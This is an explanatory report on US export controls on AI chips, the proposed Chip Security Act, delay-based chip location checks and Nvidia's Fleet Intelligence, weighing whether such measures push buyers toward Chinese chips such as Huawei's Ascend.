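# Do export controls and mandatory chip security features speed up China's move to its own AI chips?

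## Export controls, chip security features and China's move to its own AI chips

The United States controls exports of the chips used to train and run large AI models, and since October 2022 it has kept the most powerful ones from Chinese buyers. In December 2026 Congress was close to also requiring that advanced chips sold abroad come with a way to check their location. Officials, chip companies and researchers disagree about whether such measures make China replace US chips with its own faster, and whether they also push buyers in other countries towards Chinese suppliers.

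On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the leading US chip designer, said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. IANS reported that the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the US Commerce Department. If a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur could also get the Ascend 910C from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, it would have to choose between Nvidia's better chips and a weaker chip without the American condition. The more such companies choose Huawei, the more sales Nvidia loses and the less of the world's computing power the US government can track.

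### AI chips and the US hold on their supply

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models in data centres. It performs many simple multiplications and additions at once and needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. China makes only small quantities of HBM. Developers link very large numbers of AI chips together. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and note that the computing power used for the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade.

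Very few companies supply this equipment. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the scanners that print circuits onto silicon. Nearly all the important firms are in the United States or allied countries. The US government also claims authority over many chips that never enter the United States. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, an item made abroad with US technology or tools can need a US licence. American regulators can therefore restrict a chip that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan, wherever it is sent next.

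O'Gara and colleagues give another reason why regulators focus on chips. Unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, a chip is a physical object that only one owner can use at a time. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them doesn't affect the chips in phones, cars and washing machines. Regulators have this leverage only while buyers lack a good substitute, which China's own chips could become.

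### US controls from October 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the original rules on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing equipment, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS later described the aim as restricting China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them. A ban on chips gives Chinese firms a reason to make their own, but the ban on equipment makes that harder, which complicates any claim that controls cause indigenization.

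On 17 October 2023, BIS revised its 2022 limits on chip exports to close a gap. Those limits had depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia had responded by making versions for China with slower links. The revision replaced that criterion with "performance density", roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, it covered weaker chips than before and extended licensing to 43 countries to stop shipments that reached China through intermediaries. It took effect on 17 November 2023.

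Nvidia then sold China the H20, a chip weak enough to fall below the new limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped those sales by requiring a licence, but it reversed the decision in July. By about August Beijing itself was blocking the purchases, according to *China's customs agents are told Nvidia's H200 chips not permitted*, a Reuters report in The Business Times.

President Trump went further on 8 December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with roughly six times the H20's performance, in return for a 25% payment to the US government. The implementing rule of January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions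 of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 or H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The conditions also limited China to half the number of chips that Nvidia sold to US customers. Nvidia had stopped these shipments by 17 November 2026, after Beijing restricted imports. The H200 was by then two generations behind the company's best chip, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

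The newest control concerns chips that Chinese companies use without owning. A firm in Beijing can rent time on Nvidia processors in a Malaysian data centre, train a model there and bring the model home without any chip entering China. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, but the remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, changes that. It requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750. This is less than one per cent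 of the size of the 100,000-chip clusters that O'Gara and colleagues consider.

Much of the burden falls on third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns them, and that the duty continues after delivery, so an operator that later starts renting above the threshold to Chinese firms needs a licence for chips it already has. Operators that were doing so before publication have 90 days to obtain one. Computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

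The same rule introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The US government sees a high risk of diversion there, meaning that lawfully exported chips could be moved to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier reports monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide system of country tiers that the Trump administration had never enforced.

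The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently assuming it lacked that power. The agency's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which the firm takes as a sign of division within the government.

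### Three measures of indigenization

Indigenization here means replacing foreign chips with chips that Chinese companies design and make. Analysts measure it by the domestic share of purchases, the number of domestic chips, or the total computing power those chips supply. These figures can move in opposite directions, and much of the public disagreement comes from people citing different ones.

In a hypothetical example, a country's companies buy 80,000 foreign chips and 20,000 domestic ones in the first year. Each foreign chip has a computing power of 10, and each domestic chip has a power of 4. The table compares that year with two possible later years. In one, the foreign government cuts off most sales, and domestic makers ship a weaker chip because they are short of good memory. In the other, foreign sales continue freely and the whole market grows.

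| | Starting year | Later year, foreign chips mostly denied | Later year, foreign chips sold freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought | 80,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Domestic chips bought | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Power of one domestic chip | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Domestic share of purchases | 20% | 75% | 17% |
| Computing power of domestic chips | 80,000 | 75,000 | 160,000 |
| Computing power of all chips bought | 880,000 | 175,000 | 2,160,000 |

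Under denial, the domestic share nearly quadruples and domestic units rise by half, but the computing power of domestic chips falls slightly and the country's total computing power drops by four fifths. With free sales, the domestic share shrinks even though the domestic industry doubles its output. Someone who believes that denial spurs domestic makers might put 60,000 chips in the middle column instead of 30,000, and the arithmetic is consistent with either number. The example shows only that a rising domestic share is weak evidence of a stronger domestic industry, because the share also rises when foreign chips disappear. Showing that controls *sped up* indigenization also requires an estimate of what Chinese firms would have made without them.

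Chinese companies also rent chips remotely, which makes their move to domestic chips harder to measure. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). That estimate predates any effect of the new rule. If it is roughly right, counting only the chips that Chinese companies buy leaves out a large part of what they use and overstates how far they have moved to domestic hardware.

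### Why the origin of chips matters for AI agreements

If governments agreed to limit dangerous AI development, for instance by capping the size of training runs, each would want to check that the others were complying. O'Gara and colleagues describe mechanisms built into chips that could report how much computing a training run used, how many chips it connected and where they were, or that would let a chip operate only under a valid licence. The proposals are still at the research stage, and the hardware would have to withstand tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly including states. The mechanisms also work only on chips that have them, so to check other chips an inspector would need the owner's consent to another method, such as a visit to the data centre.

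Computing power is the relevant measure here. If only foreign chips in the hypothetical country carried monitoring features, unmonitored chips would supply 9% of the computing power bought in the starting year and 43% in the year of denial. The country would buy far less computing power in the year of denial, so there would be less to monitor, but outsiders could monitor a much smaller share of it.

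### Denying chips and attaching conditions to them

Chip controls work in different ways, so it is misleading to treat them as one cause with one effect, as public argument tends to do. Of three bills before Congress in December 2026, two would deny China technology and one would set a condition on chips still for sale. According to the reporter Maggie Eastland, congressional leaders had agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict the tools China could use to make its own chips. The Chip Security Act would require a mechanism for tracking the location of chips that are still for sale or monitoring inventories.

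What Chinese companies did after the bans of 2022 and 2023 is poor evidence of how buyers would respond to a required location check. Companies that were denied American chips could only buy domestic ones, rent abroad, smuggle or go without, whereas a buyer offered an American chip with a location check could weigh the better chip against the intrusion. The H200 chips were offered with conditions attached, but those sales aren't a clean test either, because Beijing told companies not to buy and they were hardly choosing freely.

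Washington mostly wants US chips sold to buyers outside China, but these buyers face paperwork, customer checks and perhaps tracking. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the November rule does not ban US chips in allied countries. A licence requirement still brings delay and some risk of refusal, so for a data centre in Thailand it falls between a condition and a denial. Buyer flight, the switch away from US chips because of the conditions attached to them, mainly concerns buyers outside China.

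One measure can also affect the two groups differently. The remote-access rule sets conditions for a data-centre operator in Malaysia, which must know its customers and get a licence before renting Chinese firms more than a modest cluster. For the Chinese tenant, the same rule may amount to a denial. Similarly, a location check is a condition for the lawful owner in Singapore, but if it succeeds, it cuts off supply to buyers in Shenzhen who hoped to receive smuggled chips.

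Governments can also allow chip sales on certain conditions instead of blocking them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a government worried about smuggling through third countries might extend its controls to them, and that reliable location checks could let companies keep selling there instead. A buyer's view of the check then depends on whether it would otherwise have got an unrestricted chip or no chip. Their scenario also includes deactivating chips that turn up in a prohibited country. Unlike checking a chip's location, this requires a kill switch, a function that lets someone other than the owner disable the chip remotely.

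## What the Chip Security Act requires and how chip location is verified

The Chip Security Act would oblige the Commerce Department to require a check meant to detect whether advanced AI chips sold abroad end up in China. The May 2025 version called for location verification on every exported chip and told officials to study ways of altering smuggled chips. By June 2026, the bill allowed Commerce to accept audits instead and no longer asked for that study. Critics and defenders of the bill are sometimes discussing different versions.

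### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House bill a week later. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a substitute, which replaces the bill's whole text, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

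Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Huizenga filed a full text of the act as an amendment to the House version on 28 June 2026 (U.S. Congress, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act in the final package. When Eastland reported this, congressional leaders had not released the final text and both chambers still had to pass the package. Her sources said only that the three bills had changed very little.

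The AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell-class chips would also apply to other "countries of concern". The bill also aims to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (Match) Act (U.S. Congress, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026) would have US officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools for China and then impose controls beyond US borders. These controls would include requiring US permission to service restricted tools.

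### How the text changed

U.S. Congress' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute dated 15 July 2025, rewrote much of the Chip Security Act. The table compares it with the original bill and with Huizenga's text of June 2026.

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days and proposed rules after 270 |
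| What the check must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Methods | Any that verify location | Audits, company certifications, signal-delay checks or others | Much the same list, and Commerce may vary the method by region and company |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
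| Further mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches and geofencing | No mention | The Act does not direct Commerce to require them | The same |
| Waiver | None | Only after a new foreign direct product rule has failed | Available on three conditions |

The substitute that the committee approved in March 2026 resembles the later texts. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), its mechanisms could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. Huizenga's June text allows the same options, although the two may differ in detail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) still quotes the older wording when describing the bill that the committee passed.

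All versions cover chips in export category 3A090, computers in category 4A090, and some related categories. The June 2026 text covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, and excludes central processing units and network switches. It would not cover graphics cards sold for gaming or any chip inside the United States. The duties would not apply to manufacturers such as TSMC for chips they make but don't design.

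The main duty also became narrower. Under the May 2025 bill, a licence holder had to report promptly if it had credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in its licence application, had reached a different user, or had been tampered with. If an operator in Kuala Lumpur moved its chips across town without telling anyone, the exporter might have had to report it. The June 2026 text is about chips that go illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to any other country that Commerce names, so a move across town would probably not have to be reported. Commerce could still require a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, but it would first have to allow reasonable time to repair or recheck the mechanism.

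The study of further mechanisms was probably what most alarmed people who feared remote control. The May 2025 bill gave Commerce and the Defense Department a year to examine "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip was computing, and ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. If Commerce judged any such mechanism appropriate, it had to require it within two years. A foreign buyer could reasonably have read this as a route from a location check to a kill switch. The June 2026 text no longer names either item. It keeps the study of methods to prevent tampering, but still lets Commerce look at any other method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use.

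The Act would not require Commerce to demand kill switches or geofencing, but it would not ban them either. (Geofencing usually means that a device stops working outside a permitted area.) Under one clause, nothing in the Act may be read as *directing* Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, and kill switches and geofencing are listed as examples. The clause also covers mechanisms that meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity and location checks that need physical changes to hardware. But a neighbouring clause preserves the department's enforcement authority under other laws, so the Act would not stop Commerce from using whatever power it already has, and buyers would have no guarantee against these features.

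The June 2026 text also makes some provision for buyers who might switch to foreign chips. Commerce would assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips are with American ones, and it could waive the requirements if it found all three of the following: that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security interests, and that its existing export powers have not dealt with the problems caused by a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the Act. Lost sales to Huawei would therefore not be enough on their own. Commerce would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Many buyers would already have ordered foreign chips by the time Commerce could quantify the lost sales.

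The requirement might also keep some buyers from getting chips. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to deny more export licences under the committee's version, though it gives no figure. It also expects BIS to need only ten more full-time employees, so exporters and operators would presumably have to do most of the checking.

### Measuring distance by delay

The most discussed method verifies a chip's location using the time it takes to answer a message. It relies on attestation, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that lets a chip prove its identity cryptographically with a secret key stored inside it. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration ran on ordinary rented cloud servers.

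Suppose that an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Kuala Lumpur, and that a trusted "landmark" server stands at a known address in Singapore. A check would go like this:

1. The server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and verifies that the signature belongs to the chip in question. Since the number was new, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
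4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The conversion needs only the speed of the signal. The message has to travel to the chip and back, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 4 ms, the signal has travelled at most 800 km there and back, so the chip is within 400 km of the server in Singapore. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 300 km away, so a chip there could pass. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would need at least 45 ms to reply over fibre. A cautious inspector might instead use the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond, in case someone had set up a radio link. A 4 ms reply would then place the chip within 600 km, and a reply from Beijing would take at least 30 ms, still far longer than 4 ms.

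The response time gives only an upper bound on the chip's distance. Router delays, indirect cable routes and the time the chip takes to compute its signature all make it seem farther away than it is. If the chip in Kuala Lumpur has a poor connection and answers after 50 ms, the result doesn't rule out Beijing, but it isn't evidence that the chip is there. The test therefore clears a chip that answers quickly, but a slow answer is only a reason to try again or look more closely.

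How close the server must be depends on the border. A 400 km circle around Singapore excludes China, but it includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so it cannot show which of the three countries the chip is in. Hanoi is harder because the Chinese border is only about 130 km away at its nearest. A server there would need a reply within about 1.3 ms to rule out the chip being across the border, and the chip's own processing might use up much of that time. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmark servers near places with a high risk of diversion. Replies to several servers also help, since the chip must be where all their circles overlap.

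Avellar and Grunewald list several ways to cheat. Someone could deliberately add delay to hide where a chip is, or use private "dark" fibre and fast links to make it seem to be somewhere else. Neither trick can make a chip in Beijing answer a server in Singapore within 4 ms, because no cable carries a signal faster than light. They would work better against a system that estimated a chip's position from typical internet delays or set generous time limits. Two other attacks are more serious. An adversary who took over a landmark server could record false times, and one who stole the chip's key could have another device near the server answer in the chip's place.

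A chip can also respond to a location check only when it has power and a network connection. The check can't locate chips while they sit in a warehouse or on a ship, and according to Transformer, smuggling typically happens in transit. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US research group, told the publication that smugglers usually re-export chips through a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia, then relabel them for China. Those chips might never contact a landmark server. The method would catch them only if the rules treated a missing response as a failed check and someone investigated. The June 2026 text would let Commerce write such a rule but does not require one.

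The exchange reveals that a particular chip is switched on, roughly when it answered, and that it is within some distance of the server, but not the exact building. It doesn't expose the data on the chip, the model the owner is training or the customer renting the time, because the chip signs only the random number it received.

If an agency matched the results of repeated location checks on thousands of chips with sales records, it could estimate how much computing power each company has, in which country, and when new machines come online. All versions of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep a record of exported chips with their locations and current users. A company or government might regard this information as sensitive even if nobody could read its files. The June 2026 text would also require Commerce to clarify how its rules would apply in countries with data localization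 or privacy laws.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, which it described as software that data-centre operators install themselves to monitor the "health, integrity and inventory" of their chips. TRT World reported at the time that installation would be optional and that the software estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers, the same principle as the landmark check. The location feature was due to appear first on Blackwell chips and possibly later on older generations.

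Besides checking location, the tool uses telemetry, the readings that a chip produces about its own condition and performance. An operator with 5,000 chips might use these readings to find the ones that are overheating. The same installation can help an auditor count the chips, confirm their identities and see roughly where they are. The operator may want the monitoring, but it has to run more Nvidia software than a simple signed reply would need.

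By the end of November 2026, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia said it would also check customers' sites after delivery. Its new rule for foreign neoclouds is a condition of sale that Nvidia could loosen or drop by itself. A rule under the Chip Security Act would bind Nvidia's American competitors too.

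Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that location checks are impossible. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called the bill's requirements potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course the company could comply. But they "never put anything in writing", and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, which Infobae relayed from MIT Technology Review. Using the software on 100,000 chips with cooperative owners doesn't show how well it would work if an owner tried to deceive it. Nvidia had told Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

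### Four kinds of control over a chip

People use "tracking" and "backdoor" for arrangements that give outsiders very different powers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, described it as a rule that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged", although the June 2026 text would let Commerce accept audits with no tag at all. It helps to keep four arrangements apart:

- A *location report* gives someone outside the company an idea of where a chip is. The landmark check is an example, and it leaves the chip's operation alone.
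- *Inventory monitoring* establishes which chips an operator has and whether any are missing. Software can do this, but so can an inspector who walks through the data centre with a list of serial numbers. The chip then needs no new function.
- *Remote disabling* means stopping a chip from a distance with a kill switch.
- An *operating licence* makes a chip's use depend on a valid permission, which the chip has to verify before it can run or connect.

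The Chip Security Act requires evidence of the first or second kind. If an exporter learned under the Act that 500 of its chips had gone from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, it might have to tell BIS, and prosecutors might charge the people who moved them, but the chips would keep working. Supporters of stricter enforcement see this as a weakness. It is also the bill's most reassuring feature for lawful buyers, because an error in the system could lead to an awkward inquiry but would not shut down a data centre.

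Foster wants to go further. Infobae reports that he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. A chip with a kill switch runs until someone sends the order to stop, so a smuggler might keep it running by disconnecting it from the network. If licences expire under Foster's scheme, a chip would stop unless its licence was renewed, so disconnecting it would not help the smuggler for long.

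The same feature would make a lawful foreign owner more dependent on the United States. Washington could close a data centre in Malaysia by declining to renew the licences, without even contacting it. A buyer who accepts a location check under the current bill might well refuse renewable licences, and might also wonder whether accepting the check now makes a licence requirement more likely later.

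## The case that controls and mandates push buyers to Chinese suppliers

The US chip industry argues that security mandates will reduce trust in US chips, and that many foreign buyers who worry about where location checks might lead will look for another supplier. It also argues that when export bans stop Chinese companies from buying from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei instead, and Huawei uses the money to catch up.

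### Jensen Huang's case for selling to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the company should be able to sell to China. On an earnings call in 2025, he complained that the country's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry" and said that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Baptista and Pan of Reuters note that he has repeatedly said US policy forced Nvidia to cede that market to Huawei, though Nvidia still shipped more AI chips in China than Huawei did in the first half of 2026. AMD, a US competitor of Nvidia, has also warned that tighter controls could speed up China's efforts to build a fully domestic chip industry, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced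 chip exports to China* (2025).

Huang made this argument more fully to House committees on 1 December 2026, in a statement printed in CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. He said restrictions on US suppliers can give companies such as Huawei "a protected home market to build scale", from which they can develop competing technologies and standards and spread Chinese influence. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where he said the United States had mistakenly ceded leadership to China. He also argued that Washington has more say over who gets the most advanced chips if American technology is the global standard.

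Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that decoupling from China would "immediately concede 40-50-60% of the world to China", according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026). It's unclear whether he meant a share of sales, users or countries. He added, "You'll never be allowed to win it back." If that is right, even a temporary ban does permanent harm, and Washington can't safely wait for Chinese chips to improve before it reopens sales.

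Huang accepts some limits on sales. He told the House committees that national security must set the boundaries, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. But a year earlier he had said that Chinese buyers "won't accept" degraded chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Together these positions leave a narrow range of chips to sell, since each must be far enough behind the best to keep America ahead but good enough for China to want. If bans protect Huawei, the bans Huang accepts do too, so his disagreement with supporters of stricter controls is partly about how much to deny.

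Nvidia would profit from more sales to China, and Senator John Kennedy said in December 2025 that he didn't consider Huang an objective source on the question. Nvidia's financial interest is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but the argument could still be correct.

### From a lost order to a stronger competitor

Written out as a chain of cause and effect, the industry's argument has four steps:

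1. A buyer that loses access to US chips, or trust in them, orders from a Chinese company.
2. The Chinese company spends the revenue on production capacity and research.
3. Its new customers find faults in the chips and write software for them.
4. Better chips and software win further orders, including from buyers outside China.

Export controls now affect buyers outside China too. After BIS issued its remote-access rule in November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. An operator that had planned to expand a data centre in Bangkok now has a reason to ask Huawei for a quote, even if it has no objection to American security features. It could also wait for a licence or rent computing power elsewhere, in which case the controls would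 not have pushed it to a Chinese supplier.

Suppose a Chinese internet company planned to spend $1 billion on Nvidia chips but spends $600 million on Huawei's instead. Huawei can use that money to hire engineers and to pay in advance for factory capacity and memory. The prospect of such orders can also attract investors. Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of graphics processors, raised about $1.13 billion when it listed its shares in Shanghai in December 2025, and their price rose 500% that day, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. Investors were clearly willing to fund a Chinese chip designer, although that doesn't show that US controls were the reason. If Chinese factories are already running at full capacity and nobody can supply more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), another $600 million of orders might only make customers wait longer in the short term.

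The third step depends less on factories than on software. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and those programs need reworking before they run well on Huawei's chips. The first customer to switch might need a year to move its programs and report hundreds of faults, while one that switches after Huawei has fixed those faults might need a month. A company that can buy Nvidia chips freely has little reason to go first, but a ban gives it one. This may be the most persuasive part of the industry's argument, because a fairly small number of chips can support a great deal of software work.

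On this view, selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Louis-Vincent Gave of the financial firm Gavekal compared the strategy to a drug dealer's, because Nvidia would "hook" China and then have power over it.

The fourth step leads back to the first, so the total effect depends on how much each round of orders adds to the next. Suppose every $100 of orders improves Huawei's products enough to win another $20 the following year. That $20 then brings in $4, and so on, and the total approaches $125. If every $100 wins another $80 instead, the total approaches $500. People who agree with every step can therefore still disagree by a factor of four about how much a ban helps Huawei.

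### Trust in a chip that outsiders can query

The Chip Security Act would leave most foreign buyers free to buy US chips, so the industry's case against it starts with lost trust. On 3 March 2026 John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), said its members, which include Nvidia, could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". According to the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), rushing to legislate them could undermine global trust in American chips. The version the House committee approved three weeks later would accept on-site audits, so his objection to on-chip mechanisms applies to only some of the ways to comply.

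Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, argues in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a government mandate to verify chips' location would create an impression of deepening US control, and that Chinese companies would then market their chips as "tracking-free". He accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location without a mandate. Flynn says that friendly countries already worry about the security and privacy of US technology, and that some are replacing American software with open-source alternatives or banning certain US products from government use. He calls these worries unfounded but expects them to cost sales anyway, so even a safe location check could drive away buyers who believed it was dangerous.

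A stronger version of the argument assumes that the buyer understands the law. Even if a foreign government knows that the Chip Security Act doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, it can't easily inspect everything a chip's internal software does or control what Congress passes next. If the vendor or Washington can query a chip remotely, the foreign government has to consider what other commands they might be able to send, now or after a software update. Cautious officials plan for what another country could do in a crisis, and a promise in a statute doesn't change those plans much.

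How much the fear of a remote shutdown pushes buyers to Chinese suppliers depends on what the alternative costs. A hypothetical state-owned bank in Jakarta can buy a suitable Nvidia system for $200 million or a Huawei system that does the same work for $260 million. A remote shutdown during a crisis would cost it $1 billion. If the bank only weighs expected losses and sees no such risk from Huawei, it should pay the extra $60 million once it puts the chance of an American shutdown above 6%. A location check that raised its estimate from 1% to 3% wouldn't change the decision, but one that raised it from 5% to 7% would. The buyers most likely to switch are therefore those that were already worried about a shutdown.

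The bank would have some of this exposure without the Act, since Nvidia's chips already run Nvidia's software and need its updates. China's internet regulator complained about the H20 in July 2025, when the Chip Security Act was only a bill. The regulator claimed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

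Flynn also worried that the bill might lead to "workload verification". The June 2026 text no longer mentions it, but a buyer might note that Congress changed the text considerably within a year and could do so again.

### A new way in for attackers

Nvidia answered the regulator in August 2025 with a post in English and Chinese by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In the post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber denied that the company's chips had any of these and urged policymakers not to require them. He wrote that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

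Reber distinguished such controls from monitoring and diagnostic software that customers knowingly agree to use. A customer can remove or patch faulty software, but a flaw built into the chip may last as long as the chip.

Writing about the original 2025 bill, Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy applied the security argument to location checks. American and allied organizations would buy the same chips as everyone else, so an attacker could exploit a flaw in the mechanism against them too. The attacker might locate military or government chips, or disable them through the mechanism. Older chips might keep the flaw after the rules changed. O'Grady also warned that extra components and processing could make the chips slower and less attractive to foreign buyers, some of whom might turn to Chinese suppliers.

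He doubted that the check would achieve much in return. An accurate reading might show that a chip is in Singapore without revealing whether it belongs to Google's regional cloud or to a shell company training a model for a Chinese firm.

Both Reber and O'Grady cite the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a backdoor that let the government read messages. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data field that the government relied on, and so keep the encryption while shutting the government out. O'Grady writes that the flaw allowed unauthorized access through the backdoor, which isn't quite right. The episode is better evidence that determined users can defeat a mandated mechanism than that strangers will break in through it. It still supports the commercial argument, since only one commercial phone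 ever included the chip.

The danger depends largely on what the mechanism can do. An on-site audit gives hackers no new way into a chip, and a signed reply to a landmark server adds only a small weakness. Monitoring software that runs all the time and reports to a central server gives attackers more to exploit. A kill switch would be far worse, since one stolen credential might shut down thousands of machines. O'Grady wrote that manufacturers would "in effect" have to install a kill switch, but he based this on the study of ways to modify smuggled chips, and the June 2026 text no longer requires that study.

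### Nvidia's change of position in late 2026

Nvidia once responded to proposals for tracking hardware by saying "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to Tom's Hardware. As late as October 2026, it told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion of US chips was insignificant, according to Infobae. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation for alleged smuggling. He was back in charge eleven days later, and Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement on 30 November.

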